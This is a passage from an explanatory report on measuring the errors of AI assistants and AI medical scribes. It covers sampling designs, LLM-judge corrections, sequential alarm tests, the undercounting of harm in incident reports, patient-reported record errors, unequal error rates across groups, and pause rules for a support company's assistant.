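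Sampling with the scores found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same sample size. Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, but Dobi and colleagues ran a simulation in which 0.5% of items broke the rules. Using the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the precision of sampling without scores would take roughly 70% fewer labels. When they relied on the scores much more heavily, by raising them to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval became almost three times as wide because a few items with enormous weights dominated the result, as in the bottom row of the table.

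Dobi and colleagues then made the scores less accurate, as might happen when a model becomes outdated. The estimates stayed correct on average, and the interval widened by 27% or 63%, depending on how bad the scores were. This is encouraging, but even the worst scores in the test were still higher on average for violations than for harmless items, so the test doesn't cover a new kind of violation that the model scores near zero. The minimum chance of selection means such items can still be selected, but if that chance is tiny, they may not appear in the sample for a very long time. The confidence interval won't show that they are missing, because the company calculates it from the items it selected.

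Pinterest also works on a larger scale than most organisations, labelling between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each type of violation. It can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. A language model does the labelling and people check a random subset, so false alarms are a problem when violations are rare, as with the LLM judges described earlier. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the items it flags are false alarms.

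### Combining a judge with human checks

The company might hope to save checks by having an LLM judge read everything and using people only to correct its count. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* sets out its simplest form:

estimated rate = judge's flagged rate − average excess of the judge's flags over human findings.

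The company measures the excess on a random sample that people also check. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier, this doesn't require a separate estimate of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

The judge in the running example flags about 1.02% of conversations, and nearly all of its flags are false alarms. Suppose people check 1,000 conversations and find no serious errors, but the judge has flagged ten of them. The judge's rate in this sample is 1.00 percentage point too high. Subtracting that from 1.02% gives an estimated error rate of 0.02%, which happens to be right. But the number of false flags in a sample this size typically varies by about three through chance. If the judge had flagged 13, the estimate would be −0.28%, which is impossible.

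The formula for the method's variance implies that its estimate is typically off by about 159 serious errors a month. If the company ignored the judge and used only the 1,000 human checks, its estimate would typically be off by 22. A refined version of the method weights the judge's flags by how much they improve the estimate. In this case the best weight is less than 2%, and it saves the company about 15 checks in every 1,000.

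The same judge is very useful for common errors. If 5% of conversations contain an error of any severity, the refined version makes 1,000 human checks as informative as about 3,500, because most of the judge's flags are then on real errors and so help estimate how many there are.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that people check a random sample of conversations and label them correctly. If staff mostly check conversations the judge has flagged, they will see its false alarms but few of the errors it missed, and the correction will be wrong. With a random sample, the estimate stays unbiased even if the judge misses a whole class of errors, as many judges do with omissions. But the judge doesn't help measure that class, so the company depends on the human checks to find those errors, with the limits of a small sample. If the people checking miss them too, the estimate will be too low,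 however many conversations the judge scores.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an alternative that limits how good or bad the judge can plausibly be. This makes estimates less variable, especially when there are few human labels, but adds a small bias. A bias that hardly matters when the error rate is 5% could be larger than the rate itself when errors occur in one conversation in 5,000.

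### Looking at the results every month

The sample sizes so far assume that the company waits until it has all its data and then tests once. No manager would wait ten years to look. But if the company runs a new comparison each month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Adding each month's data to the previous months' and testing the total reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ten such tests raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

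Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data. A simple one, based on the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, keeps a running score of how well the data fit a doubled error rate compared with the old one. For the support company, the score starts at 1. Each serious error that staff find doubles it, because such an error is twice as likely at a rate of 0.04% as at 0.02%. Every 1,000 error-free checks reduce the score by about 18%, because they fit the lower rate better. The company raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the rate is still 0.02%, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often staff look at the score.

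Five serious errors within about 2,300 checks would set off the alarm. If an update increased serious errors tenfold, to 100 a month, the alarm would go off after just under three months on average. If they only doubled, it would take much longer, a little over 40,000 checks or about three and a half years.

This method needs fewer checks than the two-group comparison partly because it treats the old error rate as known. If the rate had always been 0.04% and the company had underestimated it, the alarm would eventually sound even though nothing had changed. A long good period can also delay a justified alarm, because the score falls well below 1 and has to rise again. Dolin and colleagues mention a control chart called CUSUM, which others have used to monitor medical AI. It avoids this delay by never letting the score fall below its starting point, but it will eventually raise a false alarm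 if it runs long enough.

All of these sequential methods depend on what reviewers recognise as an error. If an update causes the assistant to leave out a warning and nobody on the quality team notices, each affected conversation counts as a clean check. The score then falls, and the company becomes more confident that nothing has changed.

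## How can an organisation learn of harm its metrics leave out?

An omission that a quality team misses may be obvious to the person it concerns. A patient knows which drugs she is allergic to, and the customer in the running example knows that the warehouse refused his refund. An organisation can ask these people, or it can check what happened to them afterwards.

### Why complaints and incident reports undercount

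A complaint is useful only if the customer discovers the error, reports it, and reaches someone who connects it to the assistant. Of the ten customers a month who receive a serious error, suppose eight find out, half of those complain, and staff trace one in four complaints back to the assistant's answer. The company then learns of

10 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1

serious error a month. That one complaint may lead staff to other customers who got the same answer, but the number of complaints is a poor guide to the error rate. If the company adds a button for reporting wrong answers, complaints will rise even though the assistant is no worse.

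Researchers have measured a similar undercount in hospitals. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding adverse events among 795 patients at three US hospitals: the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems, an automated search of discharge codes, and a systematic review of patient records. Adverse events were injuries from medical care that required more monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or that caused death. In the review, trained staff looked for triggers, such as an order to stop a drug or give an antidote, and investigated whether the patient had been harmed. A physician then checked their findings.

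| Method | Adverse events found | Share of total | Events needing life-saving treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Discharge codes | 35 | 9% | 0 | 4 |
| Systematic record review | 354 | 90% | 14 | 4 |

The total of 393 is the sum of the three counts, so it may include some events twice, but that hardly affects the comparison. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so neglect is unlikely to explain why there were only four reports.

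The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) found a smaller but still large gap among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that these systems captured 14% of harm events. Staff did not consider 61% of the events reportable. A later HHS OIG report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also counted events that hospitals had captured through other kinds of surveillance. According to Advisory Board (2025), hospitals had missed 49% of 266 events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm.

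Most of these injuries probably had nothing to do with a faulty record, so the percentages don't apply to errors by an AI assistant. Those errors may be even harder to count, because the person filing the report also has to recognise that software played a part.

The US Veterans Health Administration, which provides healthcare to former members of the armed forces, gives staff two general-purpose chat tools for work with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In January 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) warned in a memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that the administration had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The memorandum does not describe any injured patients.

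The full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. VA OIG searched an incident system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. That is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI, staff might classify an incident by what happened to the patient, and nothing in a medical record shows which text an AI tool wrote. But staff were using the tools for clinical work, and 56 of the 135 prompts they had shared with colleagues were for writing clinical notes. The administration has agreed to add AI risks to its patient-safety monitoring, with a target date of April 2027.

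Systematic record review finds far more harm than voluntary reporting, but it depends on what the record contains. If an AI scribe leaves a patient's reaction to a drug out of the note, the omission may also remove the trigger that would have led a reviewer to investigate.

### Asking people to check their own records

Patients can compare a note with what they remember saying. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three US health systems that let them read their notes online. Of 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. One pianist had made an appointment about hand pain, but the note said there was none. Others found notes that left out allergies or described examinations that they said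 had never taken place.

The survey dates from 2017, before hospitals used today's AI scribes, so it offers a rough baseline for notes that people wrote. The 21% is not an error rate per note, because half of the patients had read four or more notes and nobody checked whether the patients were right.

Many people who find an error don't report it. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care Patients*, Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 12,334 users of Sweden's national online record service. Among people who had recently received mental health care, 51% had found an error, compared with 36% of other patients. About 42% of those who found an error or omission did nothing about it. The service has no digital way to correct a record, so patients have to telephone or raise the matter at their next appointment.

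Both surveys leave out people who never look at their records. Bell and colleagues received responses from only 22% of the patients they invited. Patients who had not studied beyond high school were 43% less likely to report a serious mistake than those with a four-year degree, and patients who spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely to report one than English speakers. These patients probably had more difficulty spotting mistakes, although their notes may have been better. In the same survey, 31% of people who worked in healthcare had found a mistake, compared with 19% of other patients, and there is little reason to think that doctors write worse notes about healthcare workers.

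Patients also need to know that there is something to check. Healthwatch, which gathers patients' views in England, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports that 69% would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output for accuracy. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments probably didn't involve one. Healthwatch wants services to tell patients about scribes when they book, and to explain whom to contact about errors.

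A professional's review does not give the affected person control over the record. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social care?*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) asked 1,102 carers in England to judge one of three versions of an invented care assessment. The table shows, in percentage points, the share who agreed with each statement minus the share who disagreed.

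| Statement | Social worker typed the notes | AI summary, checked by the social worker | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process gave enough information for a fair decision | +39 | +43 | −14 |
| The person had enough control over the assessment and what it recorded | +18 | +6 | −44 |

Some carers wrote that they wanted the person being assessed to receive the summary and be able to correct it. A social worker could read the main facts aloud before leaving so the person can correct them, which would also reach people who don't use online services. A hospital could send each patient the note and ask whether anything is wrong or missing, then telephone a random sample of those who don't reply, with an interpreter where necessary.

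This works for facts that people know about themselves. The customer who was told "sixty days" can't check that answer, because only the company knows its policy. The company would learn more by asking two months later whether the refund arrived.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

The people least likely to report errors may also be the most likely to suffer them. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites research by Koenecke and colleagues in which speech-recognition error rates were twice as high for Black speakers. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites a later argument by Koenecke and colleagues that errors also disproportionately affect people with speech or language disorders, psychiatric conditions or non-native accents. For older adults, *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive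 Impairment* (2026) cites word error rates of 15% to 34% among those with normal cognition and 23% to 34% among those with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia.

The word error rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) argues that this measure hides the harm that errors do, because an error's effect depends on where the words end up. Losing the "no" from "no chest pain" counts as one error, the same as losing an "um".

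A worse transcript does not always mean a worse note, because the language model may work out the right word from context. As Ekstrom points out, the speech-recognition studies are not direct evidence that AI scribes treat groups unequally. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* provides some early evidence about the notes themselves. It tested two scribes on simulated English and Spanish consultations in which actors read out 20 scripted interpreter errors, ten in patients' speech and ten in clinicians' speech. One scribe repeated 11 errors in its notes, 8 from patients' speech and 3 from clinicians'. The other repeated 12, with 10 from patients' speech and 2 from clinicians'. In one scene, the interpreter left out a child's wheezing. One scribe recovered it from the original Spanish, and the other omitted it.

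General practitioners have noticed similar patterns. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, they described worse summaries when patients switched between languages or more people took part in the consultation. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK doctors, 38% of the 141 who used a scribe said that having several patients or carers in the room led to more errors. Young children and disabled people who bring a carer are often in this situation. These are doctors' impressions rather than audits, but few audits have been published. None of the six evaluations Ekstrom examined reported results by language or demographic group.

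An average can improve while one group's notes get worse. The invented clinic in this table uses an interpreter in 5% of its consultations.

| | Notes with an error, before an update | Notes with an error, after it |
|---|---|---|
| With an interpreter (5% of notes) | 10% | 15% |
| Without an interpreter (95%) | 2% | 1.5% |
| All notes | 2.4% | 2.2% |

A random sample of 1,000 notes would include about 50 from interpreted consultations. If five of the 50 contained an error, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 22%, too wide to reveal the change. With 300 such notes and the same error rate, it would run from about 7% to 14%. Ekstrom therefore recommends deliberately checking more multilingual and interpreted consultations.

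### Tracing what happened next

Some errors leave evidence in another department's records, long after the assistant's own log has marked the conversation as closed.

| Later event | Errors it can reveal | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone overturns a decision on appeal | Wrong facts in an assessment | Months | People who don't appeal |
| Staff correct a record | Fabrications and omissions that a reader noticed | Days to years | Records that nobody rereads |
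| The organisation refuses a refund or demands money back | Wrong deadlines, amounts or eligibility rules | Weeks to months | People who never claim |
| A patient returns to hospital | Missed diagnoses, wrong drug instructions | Days to weeks | Harm that needs no admission |

These events don't show whether the assistant caused them. The organisation has to link each one to an earlier conversation or note, which requires a label on everything the assistant wrote, with the date and model version. The Veterans Health Administration has no such label, so it can't look back for patterns.

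The support company could use refused refunds the way hospital reviewers use triggers. Suppose the warehouse refuses 600 refunds a month, and 150 of those customers had asked the assistant about returns in the previous three months. Staff could read the 150 chats in 15 hours, at six minutes each. If eight of the ten serious errors each month concern returns, and six of those eight customers are later refused a refund, staff could find all six errors. The 1,000 random checks take 100 hours and include a serious error about once every five months.

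The method detects only the kinds of error it is designed to find. It misses invented warranty terms, as well as customers who were wrongly told that no refund was due and never sent the appliance back.

When an event has many possible causes, such as a return to hospital, reading individual cases is rarely enough to tell whether the assistant contributed. An organisation can instead keep a comparison group of people randomly assigned to the old service. If the support company kept 5% of conversations away from the assistant, it would give up about 42 of the 833 hours it saves each month. With a repeat-contact rate of 38%, it could usually detect a difference of about three percentage points in that rate within a month. It would still need years to compare serious errors, because a group that small would have only about one every two months.

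### A set of measures for the support company

The company doesn't need a large dashboard. The choices below would cover its main risks, and the times are illustrative.

| Element | Choice | What it adds | Staff time a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency metric | Staff minutes per conversation, including time spent checking answers and repairing errors | Whether the assistant still saves time after those costs | Almost none |
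| Quality measure | Share of 1,000 random conversations with an error of any severity | A good estimate of common errors | 100 hours |
| Outcome for affected people | Refunds refused after a wrong answer | Most serious errors about returns, and the names of customers to compensate | 15 hours |
| Comparison group | 5% of conversations, chosen at random | Whether customers would have done better without the assistant | 42 hours |
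| Named owner | The head of complaints | One person who must act on the results | 10 hours |

Together these take 167 hours, a fifth of the time the assistant saves. The owner should not be the manager whose bonus depends on the automation rate, and should be able to pause the rollout without asking that manager.

The company also has to decide in advance what result would trigger a pause. Wrong answers usually lead to six refused refunds a month, and chance alone will push the number above or below that. The table compares three possible limits, assuming errors occur independently.

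| Pause if the monthly count reaches | Chance of a needless pause within a year | Chance of a pause within three months if the true rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 99% |
| 12 | 22% | 90% |
| 15 | 2% | 54% |

A limit of 12 is a reasonable compromise. With it, the company can detect a doubling much sooner than with random checks, because staff read the chats most likely to contain errors and about a year of past counts already establishes the usual level. But the three months begin only when the refusals do, about six weeks after the wrong answers start, so the company still needs extra checks just after each update. A single error that could injure someone, such as unsafe advice about wiring an appliance, should also be enough for a pause.

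### The cost of checking and of waiting

For a small organisation, this much checking may take more time than the assistant saves. If the assistant saves one minute per conversation, a service with 5,000 conversations a month saves 83 hours, but 1,000 checks would take 100 hours. Taylor's pilot aimed to develop an efficient way of checking notes for safety, yet physicians assessed only 4.7% of the drafts. Small services could pool their checks with others that use the same version of the product, and do the quicker outcome review themselves.

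Pausing can also do harm. If refusals double from six a month to twelve, a month's pause prevents about six refused refunds. But if all 5,000 monthly questions about returns go to staff instead, queues will grow. Suppose 2% of those customers, or 100 people, give up waiting. If more than six of them then miss the deadline because nobody told them what it was, the pause has done more harm than good. In a clinic or a benefits office, delays could do much greater harm to the people waiting.

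A narrower pause reduces this drawback. The company could return to the previous version of the model, or have the assistant answer questions about deadlines with fixed text from the returns policy and leave everything else unchanged. A hospital could stop using an AI scribe in consultations that involve an interpreter and keep using it elsewhere.

Defenders of AI assistants can also fairly object that nobody examined the old service this closely. Bell and colleagues wrote in 2020 that systems for checking the accuracy of medical notes were "almost nonexistent", and a fifth of the patients they surveyed had found mistakes. It would be unreasonable to stop an assistant for errors that staff made as often.

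The support company can find out how many refunds were refused because of employees' wrong answers before the assistant arrived. It still has the chat logs and the list of refused refunds from the year before, so staff can review them in the same way, which takes about 15 hours for each month of records. If employees' wrong answers led to three refused refunds a month, the assistant has doubled the harm even in a normal month. If they led to fifteen, pausing the assistant at twelve refusals a month would send customers back to a less reliable service.
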